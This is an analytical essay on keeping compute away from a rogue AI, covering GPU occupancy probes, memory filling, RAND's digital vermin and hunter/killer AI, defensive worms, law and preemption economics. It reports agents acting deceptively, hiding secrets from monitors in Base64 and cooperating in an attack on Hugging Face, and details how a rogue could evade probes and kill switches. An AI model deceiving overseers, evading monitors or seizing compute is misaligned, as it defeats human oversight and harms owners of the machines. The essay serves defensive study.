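The pod's own network makes cheating easier. Data centres use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one server read another's memory with very little delay, so a server could answer from a neighbour's memory almost as quickly as from its own. Reading main memory in the same server takes roughly 70 to 200 billionths of a second, while fetching data from another server takes one to two millionths. A good timer right beside the server can detect the difference, because the timing noise there is at most a few hundred billionths of a second. A timer in another city couldn't, since light travels only about 200 metres through optical fibre in a millionth of a second.

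The inspector could also unplug the cables. If two servers are too close to distinguish by timing, the inspector can fill both at once, so that neither has spare memory for the other to use. This is a good reason to test an entire pod together, even though it means taking hundreds of accelerators out of service.

### Four probes for a GPU in use

Wiping the memory stops whatever the machine was doing. Monfared and colleagues looked for tests that could run alongside ordinary work and didn't require trusting the GPU or the computer that controls it. Each of their four tests gives the GPU a task and measures how long it takes to answer. If another program is using the same part of the chip, the answer should take longer.

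The first is a hash puzzle, like those used in cryptocurrency mining. The GPU tries inputs until one produces a hash below a target, and the verifier checks that input by computing a single hash. Monfared and colleagues use a hash function that needs a lot of memory, which makes the puzzle harder to offload to a chip built only for hashing.

The second is a verifiable delay function, a calculation that extra processors can't speed up. The GPU starts with a number g and squares it T times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number N:

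y = g^(2^T) mod N

Each squaring depends on the result of the previous one. The GPU also produces a short proof, so the verifier doesn't have to repeat all T steps. One such calculation would use little of a GPU's capacity, so the researchers ran more than a hundred at once.

In the third, the GPU multiplies two large matrices, A and B. This uses the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in language models. To check the product C, the verifier picks a random list of zeros and ones, r, and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. A wrong product passes one such check at most half the time, so it has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five. But GPUs round their results, so in practice the verifier has to allow small differences.

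The researchers ran these three probes alone and then alongside language models that were generating text. The table gives the average times.

| Probe | GPU | Alone | With a language model running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Nvidia T4 | 19.0 s | 33.3 to 51.6 s |
| Delay function | Nvidia T4 | 5.1 s | 6.0 to 9.3 s |
| Matrix multiplication | Nvidia H100 | 2.26 s | 3.0 to 4.7 s |

The delays are large, but they don't always increase with the size of the hidden model. The delay function slowed least, to 6.0 seconds, when it ran alongside the largest model tested with it, which took up about 12 gigabytes. A 9-gigabyte model slowed it to 9.3 seconds. Monfared and colleagues explain that some models mainly use the tensor cores, while others rely more on the general-purpose cores that the delay function needs. Training depends heavily on the tensor cores, so the matrix probe is the more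 natural choice for detecting it.

Hash puzzles have a different weakness, because the time needed to solve one depends on luck. Even on an idle GPU, one puzzle may take a few seconds and the next a minute, so the verifier has to average the times of many puzzles. Monfared and colleagues suggest using at least about 20, which takes over six minutes at an average of 19 seconds each. If the times follow the expected distribution and the verifier accepts false alarms in 5% of tests, a test of 20 puzzles would still miss the smaller of the two models about 18% of the time.

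### Checking that data has stayed in place

The fourth probe is the most similar to the erasure proofs. The verifier stores a large block of random data in the GPU's own memory. It then sends a fresh random number at unpredictable moments, up to two minutes apart in the experiments, and asks for a hash that depends on both the number and the stored data. A GPU that has moved the data to the server's main memory has to fetch it over a slower connection.

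On an H100 with 96 gigabytes of memory, moving 60 gigabytes of random data delayed the answer by more than 0.35 seconds. The delay was still clear when the verifier asked its questions over a network, and also when the GPU had already accessed the data to speed up its answer.

When the researchers ran a model that needed 48 gigabytes alongside 60 gigabytes of random data, the total exceeded the 96 available, so some of the data had to move and the delay appeared. Models of 2 and 9 gigabytes fitted in the remaining 36 and did not force the data out. The test can therefore miss any job that fits in those 36 gigabytes, and the verifier can close that gap only by taking memory from legitimate users.

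The probes also place different loads on the machine. In ten-minute trials alongside language models, the three computing probes noticeably slowed text generation and added power use that Monfared and colleagues call non-trivial. The memory test computed one hash at long intervals, so it added negligible power use and hardly slowed the models, but it occupied most of the GPU's memory throughout.

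Monfared and colleagues present these measurements as indicators of use, not cryptographic proof. They set no formal threshold for raising an alarm and didn't measure the false alarm rate. They tested ordinary text generation, and a hidden trainer trying to beat the test might be harder to detect. For example, it could pause whenever a puzzle arrived, unless the verifier sent puzzles continuously.

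An owner could also solve the puzzles on spare GPUs. The researchers can partly guard against this by using tiny rounding differences between GPU models to identify which model did the work. But two H100s round the same way, so an unregistered H100 could solve the puzzles in place of a registered one. The researchers accept this limitation in their setting, but an owner hiding accelerators from an inspector might well have an identical spare.

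A slow answer is also ambiguous on a rented machine, because a customer's legitimate model delays the puzzle just as an intruder's does. The probes give much clearer evidence on a chip that is supposed to be idle.

### A check now and then, or a permanent occupant

An erasure proof certifies the state of a device's memory at only one moment. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines secure erasure as requiring that, at some step during the exchange, the device's whole writable memory matches the verifier's copy. An intruder could load something new a minute later. A periodic check therefore works best just before something else, such as a guard, takes over the machine during provisioning. The cost is modest. If filling working memory takes half an hour and an hour on a chip is worth $2, one test costs $1 per chip. Testing 20 million chips every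 week would cost about $1 billion a year in lost use, or more if the test included the disks.

Permanent filling is hugely more expensive. At the same assumed $2 an hour, keeping 20 million chips out of use for a year would forgo

20 million × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $350 billion

At the $3 an hour used earlier for renting a cluster, the cost is about $526 billion a year. The stock has also grown to about 52 million H100-equivalents, which would cost about $910 billion a year at $2 an hour. Even that is probably too low, because withdrawing so many chips would raise the rent on the rest.

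Electricity is a small part of the cost of filling a machine, especially if the filler only takes up memory. *The Model Parking Tax* (2026) reports that seven idle GPUs drew about 75 watts each on average. Opening a session on a GPU, which any program must do before using it, added 26 to 67 watts, depending on the type of GPU. Once the session was open, filling 40 to 72 gigabytes of memory added less than 1 watt.

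Keeping the arithmetic units busy takes much more power. *GPU Power and Thermal Monitoring*, from the cloud company Vultr, lists about 120 watts for an idle AMD MI325X and about 660 for one running a language model. If throwaway arithmetic added that extra 540 watts to each of 20 million chips, they would need another 10.8 gigawatts. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $7.6 billion a year before cooling, around 2% of the lost rent.

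An owner willing to give up the rental income would do better to switch the chips off. Filling them permanently makes sense only if someone else doubts that they would stay off, because a filled chip, unlike an unplugged one, can keep responding to checks. Even then, sealing the machines in a room and sending an inspector would probably be cheaper.

Filling only the spare chips costs far less, because they weren't bringing in revenue. In the hypothetical data centre with 3,000 idle accelerators, running throwaway arithmetic would cost about $1.1 million a year in electricity at the same rates. Filling only their memory would cost at most about $140,000. Operators would still have to clear either kind of filler when real jobs needed the chips.

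### Filling the chips with paid work

Filling a chip with useful work pays for itself. With enough demand, the defender loses no rental income, and the extra cost is finding customers for the hours when demand is low. But paid work leaves much more room for hidden work than random data does, because it isn't designed to use up all the space.

A language model serving customers needs more memory when many people are using it and less at night. Its weights may also be compressible, or work well enough at lower precision, which would free space for something else. Perito and Tsudik describe an older attack of this kind, in which attackers compressed a device's legitimate program and put malware in the freed space. To ask questions about a customer's data, a verifier would also need a copy of it, which the customer may not want to provide.

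A model in memory could even help an intruder. Fine-tuning can leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, which take up far less space. An intruder who reached a GPU serving a suitable model would find the original weights already loaded, and a few spare gigabytes might be enough for the rest.

One partial answer is to fill only the memory the customer leaves free. If a customer used 30 gigabytes of a 96-gigabyte GPU, the 60 gigabytes of random data from the residency test could fill most of the rest, leaving 6 gigabytes for a hidden job instead of 66. The filler would have to shrink whenever the customer needed more memory, and the verifier would have to decide whether each request was honest.

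The useful work itself could also serve as the puzzle. Monfared and colleagues point to recent research in which ordinary matrix multiplication serves as a proof of work with negligible extra computation. A chip could then prove that it was busy while earning money. But training a rogue model also consists largely of matrix multiplication, so it could pass the same test, and the proof would not show whose work the chip was doing.

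Paying tenants also leave, and their chips may stand empty before the next tenant arrives. If each tenant stayed for a week and the chip then stood empty for an hour, about 0.6% of the stock would be free at any moment. For 52 million chips, that is about 300,000, nearly a hundred times the number needed for a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP. A rogue would find them hard to use, because it would have to move its work every hour and would rarely find thousands of empty chips close together. A hidden fine-tuning job on eight chips could move much more easily. The operator could use the empty hour to test the machine and wipe anything the last tenant had left in its memory. Wiping the disks as well might take several more hours, during which the operator would lose rent.

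## Software that spreads to occupy machines before an attacker does

Testing a machine or filling its memory requires the operator's help. Many operators won't give it, and others won't know anything is wrong. Software that spread by itself would reach their machines anyway. Christiano allowed this as a last resort in his comment about "free energy". RAND has analysed the idea as a response to a rogue AI, and people have released cruder versions onto real computers since 2003.

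### RAND's digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asks what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, about a rogue AI that had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. He considers exploding nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground, shutting down the internet, and releasing two kinds of specialised AI tools. Both kinds would be narrow models with little or no ability to act on their own goals.

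Digital vermin would copy themselves onto any machine the rogue AI might use and compete with it for computing power. The idea came from Vermeer's colleague Edward Geist, who originally imagined digital organisms that "went feral" and escaped a simulation into real computers. Vermeer compares the defensive version to an invasive pest released into an ecosystem that another new species is taking over. The software would behave like malware that secretly mines cryptocurrency on other people's computers, except that its calculations would be useless.

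On an ordinary computer that divides its time equally among running programs, a rogue AI with r programs and vermin with v would leave the rogue this share of the machine:

r / (r + v)

With 10 rogue programs and 90 vermin, the rogue would get a tenth of the machine's time, so a 90-day training run would take 900 days. But the rogue could start more programs too, and if it controlled the operating system, it could give the vermin no time. The vermin would also greatly slow the owner's work. If they took over all 52 million H100-equivalents for a week, the lost use would be worth about $17 billion at $2 an hour each. That might be worth paying in an emergency, but nobody would pay it every week as a precaution.

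Vermeer lists three requirements for digital vermin. They would need advanced hacking ability to get onto new systems and stay there. They would have to modify themselves well enough to colonise unfamiliar machines and compete with the rogue AI. Ideally, they would also have a kill switch so that people could remove them after the crisis. He thinks the first requirement is realistic because the rogue would presumably already have the same ability, though this assumes the rogue hasn't secured its machines against the vermin. He is unsure about the second because a sufficiently capable rogue might adapt faster and wipe them out.

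The rogue could find and use the kill switch, so Vermeer treats it as optional, adding that stopping the rogue might matter more than cleaning up afterwards. Companies already sell kill switches for their own AI agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft that blocks the credentials an agent needs to do its work. This can work because the company controls the credentials. Vermin that broke into strangers' machines wouldn't need anyone's credentials, so the switch would have to be inside the vermin, where the rogue could study it.

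Hunter/killer AI would search for the rogue and remove it, instead of just using up its resources. It would need the same hacking ability as vermin, enough skill to disrupt or eradicate an adaptable opponent, and either continuing human control or effective alignment with people. Vermeer suspects that skill and control may be incompatible. Strict limits could cause the hunter to lose to a rogue that has none, but giving it the rogue's independence could make it a threat too.

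The hunter might have a large advantage in its legitimate access to entire data centres. The rogue would have to gather computing power from scattered machines while their defenders tried to remove it. Vermeer thinks this advantage could make up for the limits on the hunter if an AI's capability depends in practice on its compute. More chips allow more copies, each searching a different network, but a thousand copies of a weaker model may not find a flaw that only a stronger one would notice.

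Vermeer concludes that AI tools seem more likely to work than his other options, though they remain highly speculative. The other options set a low standard. By his estimate, covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 nuclear detonations, and other nuclear powers could mistake a global attack for a first strike. Shutting down the internet would require many organisations abroad to cooperate, would cripple hospitals and power grids, and would at best contain the rogue without removing it. He suggests that a government could combine the options by releasing the tools first, then shutting down the internet to stop the rogue from spreading, and using the nuclear pulse only as a last resort. However, the shutdown would also stop the tools from spreading.

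The paper proposes all of this for use after a rogue AI has appeared, and doesn't propose occupying machines in advance. A government would also have to recognise what it was dealing with. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who or what was behind the attack. Officials' meetings alone could take up most of the time in which self-spreading software would be useful.

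### Whether the tool must match its enemy

In issue 436 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark objected that both of RAND's tools would have to be smart enough to compete with a hostile AI. As far as he could tell, they were therefore not really narrow tools, and either an aligned superintelligence would have built them or people would have to work alongside one to use them. He called this "a bit 'deus ex machina'", because anyone who had an aligned superintelligence would have many other options. He allowed that less capable versions might exist but thought they were quite unlikely to work.

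His objection applies most strongly to the hunter. A rogue that already controls a machine can hide from the hunter, change the machine's software and watch what the hunter does, so the hunter probably needs at least as much skill as the rogue to remove it. Muehlhauser and Salamon make the same objection to Goertzel's Nanny, that the safeguard may require solving the problem it was supposed to postpone.

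The objection is weaker for getting onto machines. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 weren't superintelligent, so a defender could have a tool with serious hacking ability without having a superintelligence. Holding a machine that the rogue AI hasn't reached yet should also be easier than taking one back, since the occupant may only need to close the flaw it came in through. Simple programs have done this for years, but they closed flaws that were already known, and a rogue AI that could discover new ones could still break in.

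### What a head start is worth

Security researchers have studied the race to occupy machines between computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another. A "white worm" is one released with supposedly good intentions, such as repairing machines before a malicious worm arrives. In *White Worms Don't Work*, Weaver and Ellis (2006) simulated a malicious worm spreading among 300,000 vulnerable machines, then released an equally fast white worm from a single machine.

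The white worm started spreading after the malicious one had infected 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the machines. At 0.1% and above, it had a negligible effect. Even at 0.01%, or 30 machines, it saved fewer than 3% of all machines in the median run. If both worms started together, the white worm would save half on average.

A short calculation explains why. Both worms look for victims at the same rate and draw on the same shrinking pool, so each grows by the same percentage in any given minute. If the malicious worm has 30 times as many machines when the race begins, it should still have about 30 times as many when the pool is empty. With A machines for the attacker and D for the defender at the start of the race, the defender's expected share of all the machines they hold at the end is

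D / (D + A)

In the simulation, each infected machine tried 200 of the internet's 4.3 billion addresses a second. With 300,000 vulnerable machines, the number infected doubles about every 50 seconds at first, and the delays in the table follow from that rate.

| Machines the attacker holds when the defender starts with one | Approximate delay | Defender's expected share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 50% |
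| 30 | 4 minutes | 3% |
| 300 | 7 minutes | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 10 minutes | 0.03% |

No government could identify an attack, agree on a response and release a worm within four minutes. An automatic release would be fast enough, but Weaver and Ellis report that the best worm detectors of the time still raised about one false alarm a day, each of which would have set off a disruptive worm. A defender could try to build a faster worm, but the attacker could copy whatever made it faster.

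The same formula applies when the defender starts first. A defender who held 3,000 machines before the attacker took its first would end up with nearly all the machines. This is the best argument for occupying machines early, and it also counts against RAND's plan to wait for a rogue AI to appear. The argument assumes that both worms need the same flaw and that neither can evict the other. An attacker with a second flaw could enter every machine the defender had occupied, no matter how early the defender started.

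Software that arrives after an attacker may also find that the flaw it needs has been repaired. Weaver and Ellis say attackers routinely repair the flaw they used, because an infected machine is valuable and they don't want to share it. Weaver and Ellis had also heard of attackers repairing unrelated flaws. Vermeer's assumption that a rogue AI would leave its machines open to digital vermin seems optimistic, since ordinary criminals were already repairing flaws twenty years ago.

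### Welchia against Blaster

The best-known white worm, Welchia, appeared on August 18, 2003. Microsoft had published a repair for a serious Windows flaw on July 16, but many people hadn't installed it. On August 11 somebody had released the Blaster worm, which used the flaw to infect more than 100,000 computers within a week. Welchia entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster if it found it, and tried to install Microsoft's repair.

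Welchia did more harm to some networks than Blaster had. As Weaver and Ellis explain, Blaster searched for new victims fairly slowly, but a fault in Welchia's search flooded local networks with traffic. The US Navy and Marine Corps network had escaped Blaster because its antivirus software recognised that worm. Staff were still testing Microsoft's patch and were about to install it when Welchia got in. According to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003), Welchia nearly halted web services on 50,000 computers, on a network with about 97,000 users. Weaver (2003), writing on a security mailing list that week, passed on a report that three-quarters of the network was unusable, and called it "the final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. In September, the State Department shut down its network for nine hours to remove Welchia.

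It is unclear how much Welchia helped. New Blaster activity had begun to fall within eight hours of the outbreak, about a week before Welchia appeared, so Welchia did not cause that decline. A year later, Blaster was still active on roughly 90,000 small networks. Welchia often failed to install the repair, and it left a back door on the machines it entered. Weaver and Ellis suspect that it removed Blaster mainly because the competing worm was making the machines unstable.

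Welchia's author programmed it to delete itself in January 2004, or after 120 days if that came first. Nobody has a reliable count of the machines it infected, but one network engineer who had tracked it since August estimated that owners had cleaned only 20 to 30% of them by the end of 2003. Once the date passed and people restarted their computers, the worm deleted itself from most of the rest and traffic returned to normal. An expiry date could partly solve Vermeer's kill-switch problem, because the software doesn't have to wait for a command that a rogue could forge. But nobody can extend the date if the crisis goes on, and a rogue that controlled the machine's clock could set it forward to make the software delete itself early.

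### Wifatch and Hajime

Later protective software caused much less trouble. Wifatch spread among home routers and other small devices, mostly by logging in with weak passwords, and tried to keep malicious software off them. According to SecurityWeek (2015), an independent researcher discovered it in November 2014 after noticing odd processes on his router. The security company Symantec watched its network for several months, estimated that it held tens of thousands of devices, and did not see its operator do anything malicious with them.

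The Verge (2015) reported that resetting a device was enough to remove Wifatch, though Wifatch could infect the device again later. A power cut could therefore undo the protection too. If the password was still weak after the restart, whichever program found the device first would take it over.

Wifatch also contained back doors through which its author could have done almost anything to the devices, so their owners had to rely on a stranger's good intentions. HotHardware's *Avenger Protector Linux.Wifatch Virus Hacks Your Router, Fends Off Malware Strikes* quotes a Symantec researcher explaining that the software accepted only commands that carried the author's cryptographic signature. Such signatures would make a kill switch harder to abuse, since a rogue AI would have to steal the signing key or find a flaw in the check.

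Hajime did much the same from 2016, on a larger scale. Its main rival was Mirai, malware that took over cameras, video recorders and routers and used them to flood websites with traffic. Both got into devices that still had their factory passwords. Once inside, Hajime blocked the routes Mirai used and displayed a message in which its author claimed to be "just a white hat, securing some systems". The security company Kaspersky counted almost 300,000 devices infected with Hajime in the spring of 2017.

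Researchers never saw Hajime attack anyone, although its operator could have sent it new functions at any time. It existed only in a device's working memory, so a restart removed it and left the device open to Mirai again, with its old password unchanged. Hajime stayed active for years by continually retaking devices, but Mirai also survived.

### Mining malware that evicts its rivals

Some of the best evidence that an early occupant can keep out a later one comes from malware that mines cryptocurrency. This malware earns money in proportion to the processing power it gets, so it commonly finds other miners on the machine and shuts them down. Rival miners do the same, so a poorly secured server can pass from one to another repeatedly without ever being free of malware.

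In the spring of 2017, a cryptocurrency miner called Adylkuzz began spreading through a Windows flaw. After infecting a machine, it blocked the network connection it had used, to keep out competitors. On May 12, the WannaCry worm used the same flaw to encrypt files around the world and demand ransoms, forcing British hospitals to cancel appointments. WannaCry couldn't get into machines where Adylkuzz had already blocked the connection. A few days later, the security company Proofpoint said that Adylkuzz might have limited WannaCry's spread, and gave an early estimate that the miner had reached hundreds of thousands of computers.

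Adylkuzz slowed down the computers it infected, used their owners' electricity and cut off access to shared files, but most owners would still have preferred it to WannaCry. Its author didn't know WannaCry was coming and wasn't trying to protect anybody, so the case is fairly good evidence that occupying a machine first can keep out another attacker even when the occupier only wants money.

None of these programs faced an intelligent opponent trying to get round it. Blaster, Mirai and WannaCry used fixed lists of flaws or passwords, so blocking those routes in was enough. The machines involved are also nearly useless for training AI. Even if each of Hajime's 300,000 devices could do a billion operations a second, which is generous, together they would have less than a third of the speed assumed earlier for one H100. Accelerators are mostly in professionally run data centres, which are harder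 to enter and where staff would notice thousands of chips doing unexplained work. An operator who reinstalled the software between customers would also remove the occupying program, just as restarting a device removed Hajime.

### The law on entering other people's machines

Weaver and Ellis note that infecting someone else's machine, even with good intentions, is a serious crime in most countries and a felony in the United States. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids knowingly sending a program and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation. It defines damage to include impairing a system's availability, which is what digital vermin would be designed to do.

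The Act exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence work by government agencies. The FBI usually gets its authority for clean-ups from a court. Since 2016, a federal rule has let a single judge issue a warrant for remote access to computers in five or more judicial districts if somebody has already damaged them without authorisation. The rule fits a clean-up after an attack, but not the occupation of healthy machines as a precaution.

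In December 2023 and January 2024, the FBI used such warrants against two networks of hijacked home and office routers, one serving Chinese state hackers and the other Russian military intelligence. In the Russian case, agents used the hackers' malware to copy and delete stolen data and malicious files. According to the Justice Department, they also reversibly changed the routers' firewall rules to keep the Russians out until the owners could take back control. This is the closest the FBI has come to holding a machine to stop an attacker from returning. In the Chinese case, the Justice Department warned that restarting a router without further precautions would leave it open to reinfection. The FBI notified the owners, going through their internet providers when it had no contact details.

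In April 2026, the FBI again targeted routers under Russian control. The Justice Department said a Russian military intelligence unit had been using them to misdirect internet traffic. iTnews reports in *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* that agents sent commands to privately owned routers without telling the owners beforehand. iTnews puts the number of routers in the thousands, but according to MeriTalk, officials gave no figure and said only that the owners were in more than 23 states.

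Two more operations followed in the autumn, both with foreign partners. Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, describes one in which authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania worked with the security company CrowdStrike against a network of infected computers that had been active since at least 2003. These computers passed instructions directly to one another, so there was no central server to seize. CrowdStrike used that design to cut the operators off from more than 15,000 machines. One of its researchers called this the company's most complex operation of its kind.

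The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (November 12, 2026) describes the latest case. With court authorisation, the department and its partners removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers and seized internet addresses that criminals had used to control it. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, and ransomware attacks that relied on it had cost 44 American victims about $28.8 million.

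These cases suggest that American courts would probably allow the government to remove a rogue AI from domestic machines it had already broken into. They are much weaker precedents for digital vermin. The FBI targeted specific malware that investigators had already studied, and made limited changes before leaving. Software that modified itself, spread to any machine it could enter and consumed the owner's computing power would be very hard to describe in a warrant. Congress could authorise it, or a president might order it in an emergency and argue about the law afterwards.

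An American warrant doesn't bind other countries, and no one can reliably keep a worm inside one country. Weaver and Ellis warn that even a government-approved worm would be subject to the laws of every country where it infected computers, and that a country it badly damaged might treat its release as an act of war. Vermin that reached Chinese AI data centres would look like an American attack, whatever Washington said about a rogue AI.

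Weaver and Ellis also point out that an owner who agrees to protection doesn't need a worm, because the owner can install a small program that receives repairs and a system that refuses network access to any machine without it. Repairs then reach exactly the intended machines, and can reach them faster than a worm because nothing has to search for targets. Similarly, an operator who wants a guard on new accelerators can install it during provisioning. Spreading software would therefore be useful only on machines whose owners had refused or neglected to do this, and whoever released it would have no legal right to enter those machines.

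## Whether occupying first favours the defender

In a race between two equally fast worms, a defender with a large enough head start ends up with nearly all the machines. The companies most likely to run trusted AI already have a head start in accelerators, which they bought lawfully. Whether that lead would stop a rogue AI from training depends on how much hardware the AI needs and what it would do to get it.

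### The lead that defenders start with

Five companies owned most of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Defenders can also borrow money, sign contracts, buy electricity and call the police, while a rogue has to do without them or get them by deception.

Defenders should usually also have better models. The best downloadable models are already months behind closed ones, and a rogue AI training on scavenged chips would probably fall further behind. If it managed one run of 10^25 FLOP every year, while the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year from 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest run would be 50 times the size of the rogue's at first and 1,250 times after two years. But a rogue that had stolen a frontier model, or was one itself, would start with a model as good as the defenders'.

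Today's agents don't seem to be trying very hard to gain power. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them, or to appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. Agents could also be clumsy at hiding what they did. *Landmark new METR report*, from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that covers AI risk, describes models trying to hide secrets from AI monitors by writing in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, which the monitors could also read. Defenders shouldn't count on such mistakes for long, because hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face a month after METR's report.

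### Copying the rogue's strategy

The argument that a lead should last takes its name from board games. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. Moving second therefore can't be an advantage, because if the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then use the same method.

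In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) applied this idea to AI. He assumed that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that captures about as much "flexible influence". Flexible influence is anything useful for almost any goal, such as money, chips and political power. For example, if a rogue AI can earn money by trading shares, people with aligned AI can do the same.

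On a common reading, the assumption implies that each side roughly keeps its share, so defenders who begin with 99% of the world's resources would end with about 99%. This result is very sensitive to any difference in growth. If a rogue began with 0.01% of all resources and its resources doubled every month relative to the defenders', it would catch up in a little over 13 months.

Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on AI alignment, objected that an AI that stays under human control may be unable to copy everything a rogue does. A corrigible AI, one that lets people correct it, has to defer to its user even when the user is wrong, and people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to approve it. Christiano replied that the user could give a very broad instruction, such as to acquire influence the user could later direct, and that the AI would then know as much as a rogue about which resources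 were worth having. Wei Dai thought this made the instructions sound narrow in discussions of safety and broad in discussions of competitiveness. Christiano answered that he had always meant what users would want on reflection, and doubted that the wording hid an important problem.

Their disagreement matters a good deal for chips. An AI that only applies a limit on training runs is fairly easy to control, but a rogue can study the limit and plan around it. An AI told to keep chips away from rogues by whatever lawful means it judged best could respond much more flexibly, but its owners would be much less able to predict what it would do.

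Some strategies aren't worth copying. A rogue AI that doesn't need food or clean air could gain by starting a pandemic, but the defenders wouldn't gain by starting another. Christiano also worried that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. In that case, some of the chips counted in the defenders' 99% would already be working for that AI.

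### What firms do to keep rivals out

Economists have studied a similar contest between firms. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery asked whether a monopolist would outbid a newcomer for the patent on a competing product. Suppose the monopolist earns $90 million a year alone, and that if the newcomer got the patent, each firm would earn $40 million. For a year's rights, the newcomer would bid at most $40 million. The monopolist would bid up to $50 million, because that is what it would lose by letting the newcomer in. In general, the monopolist wins if

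π_M > π_I + π_E

where π_M is the monopoly profit and π_I and π_E are what the incumbent and the entrant would earn as competitors. Competition usually reduces the total, so the condition usually holds.

The monopolist may buy the patent and never use it. Delbono and Lambertini (2022), in *Innovation and the persistence of monopoly under diseconomies of scope or scale*, model an auction in which a monopolist can outbid the newcomer for such a "sleeping patent" only if its existing product and the new one are close substitutes, above about 0.83 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They also show that the monopolist can lose the auction if making both products together costs it much more than making them separately.

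But an incumbent that threatens to resist a newcomer may not want to carry out the threat. If a price war would leave the incumbent with $10 million and sharing the market would leave it with $40 million, it will share, and the newcomer can work that out beforehand. In 1980 Avinash Dixit showed that spare capacity deters entry only if the threat to use it is credible. The incumbent must have already paid for the capacity, so that using it would be profitable even after a newcomer enters.

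### Where chips differ from patents

These economists did not apply their results to AI chips, but the analogy helps in comparing the plans. By Dixit's test, filler is a weak commitment because the operator clears it whenever a paying customer arrives, and a rogue with money looks like a paying customer. Paid work is a stronger commitment if the trusted tenant has a long lease that is expensive to break. A guard built into the chip is stronger still, because the owner can't easily remove it to accept a tempting offer.

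The Gilbert–Newbery condition would seem to favour the defender if the world bid for chips as one firm. A rogue AI that trained a dangerous successor could do damage worth far more than it could ever afford to pay for chips, so such a firm should be willing to outbid it. But the damage would be spread across many companies. A company that would bear 1% of it has reason to spend only 1% as much on preventing it, and each company would prefer the others to pay.

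A patent is also a single thing that one buyer can own, while the rogue can choose among millions of chips. Suppose the rogue offered $1 an hour above the going rate, and that this would persuade the tenants of 1% of the world's chips, or about 520,000, to give them up. The premium on its 7 million chip-hours would cost the rogue $7 million. Defenders would have to match the offer on all 520,000 chips, which would cost about $4.6 billion for a year. They would have to do the same for each year's new chips, and an auction wouldn't stop a rogue that preferred to steal.

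Resale weakens the analogy further. Salant (1982) showed in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* that their result assumes nobody can transfer the patent later. If owners can sell it, entrants who develop the technology more efficiently always win the patent, and firms never patent just to keep others out. Computing time is very easy to resell. A tenant with a cheap lease could sublet it at a profit to a front company working for a rogue, so filling chips with paid work protects them only if the owner forbids subletting and checks for it.

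The value of being slightly ahead depends on the kind of race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* contrasts two earlier groups of models. In one, past research doesn't affect a firm's chance of making the discovery now, so no firm can pull ahead and they all compete until one succeeds. In the other, progress is predictable, and even a tiny lead lets a firm discourage its rival while behaving like a monopolist. Buying chips resembles the predictable kind of race, but finding a better training method is closer to the unpredictable kind, and a lucky rogue could make up for a large shortage of chips.

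A defender that knows little about its opponent may also act too early. Hsu and Lambrecht's *Preemptive Patenting under Uncertainty and Asymmetric Information* analyses an incumbent that doesn't know how much its challenger would have to invest. Even a small chance that the challenger will move first gives the incumbent a reason to invest at its break-even point, where investing is worth no more to it than letting the challenger win. Defenders who don't know how close a rogue is to training could similarly spend nearly as much on occupation as it is worth to them.

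### An opponent that chooses its route

The commenter who doubted Christiano's plan to consume "free energy" pointed out that an intelligent adversary attacks the weakest link, whereas an accident strikes at random. Improving the average defence therefore does much less good than it seems to. Suppose a rogue has 20 independent ways to get enough chips, and defenders block each with 99% reliability. A single random attempt succeeds 1% of the time. A rogue that can try all 20 succeeds with probability

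1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

Failed attempts are risky for the rogue. If each failure had a 10% chance of exposing it and ending its campaign, its overall chance of success would fall from 18% to about 8%. But these figures assume that the routes are independent, and real ones aren't. One flaw in a guard that every data centre used could let the rogue into all of them, and it could search for that flaw on its own machine without alerting anyone.

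The rogue may also know the defence in advance. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, note in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that developers train AI on the methods people use to detect malicious behaviour and on public discussions of how to counter it. They compare this to giving an adversary one's war plans. They recommend better secrecy, and preparing teams and resources before any AI escapes control. That supports acting early, though they don't propose occupying chips.

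The commenter had two other worries about relying on a more sophisticated civilisation. Rival powers have strong reasons to protect their computers from each other's spies but much weaker ones to prepare for a plague that neither wants to release. Sophisticated economies can also be fragile, because companies design their supply chains for good returns in peacetime. Concentrating chips in a few large, well-guarded data centres makes them easier to occupy but creates the same weakness, because an attack or a power failure could disable much of the defenders' capacity at once.

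### Money and chips outside the law

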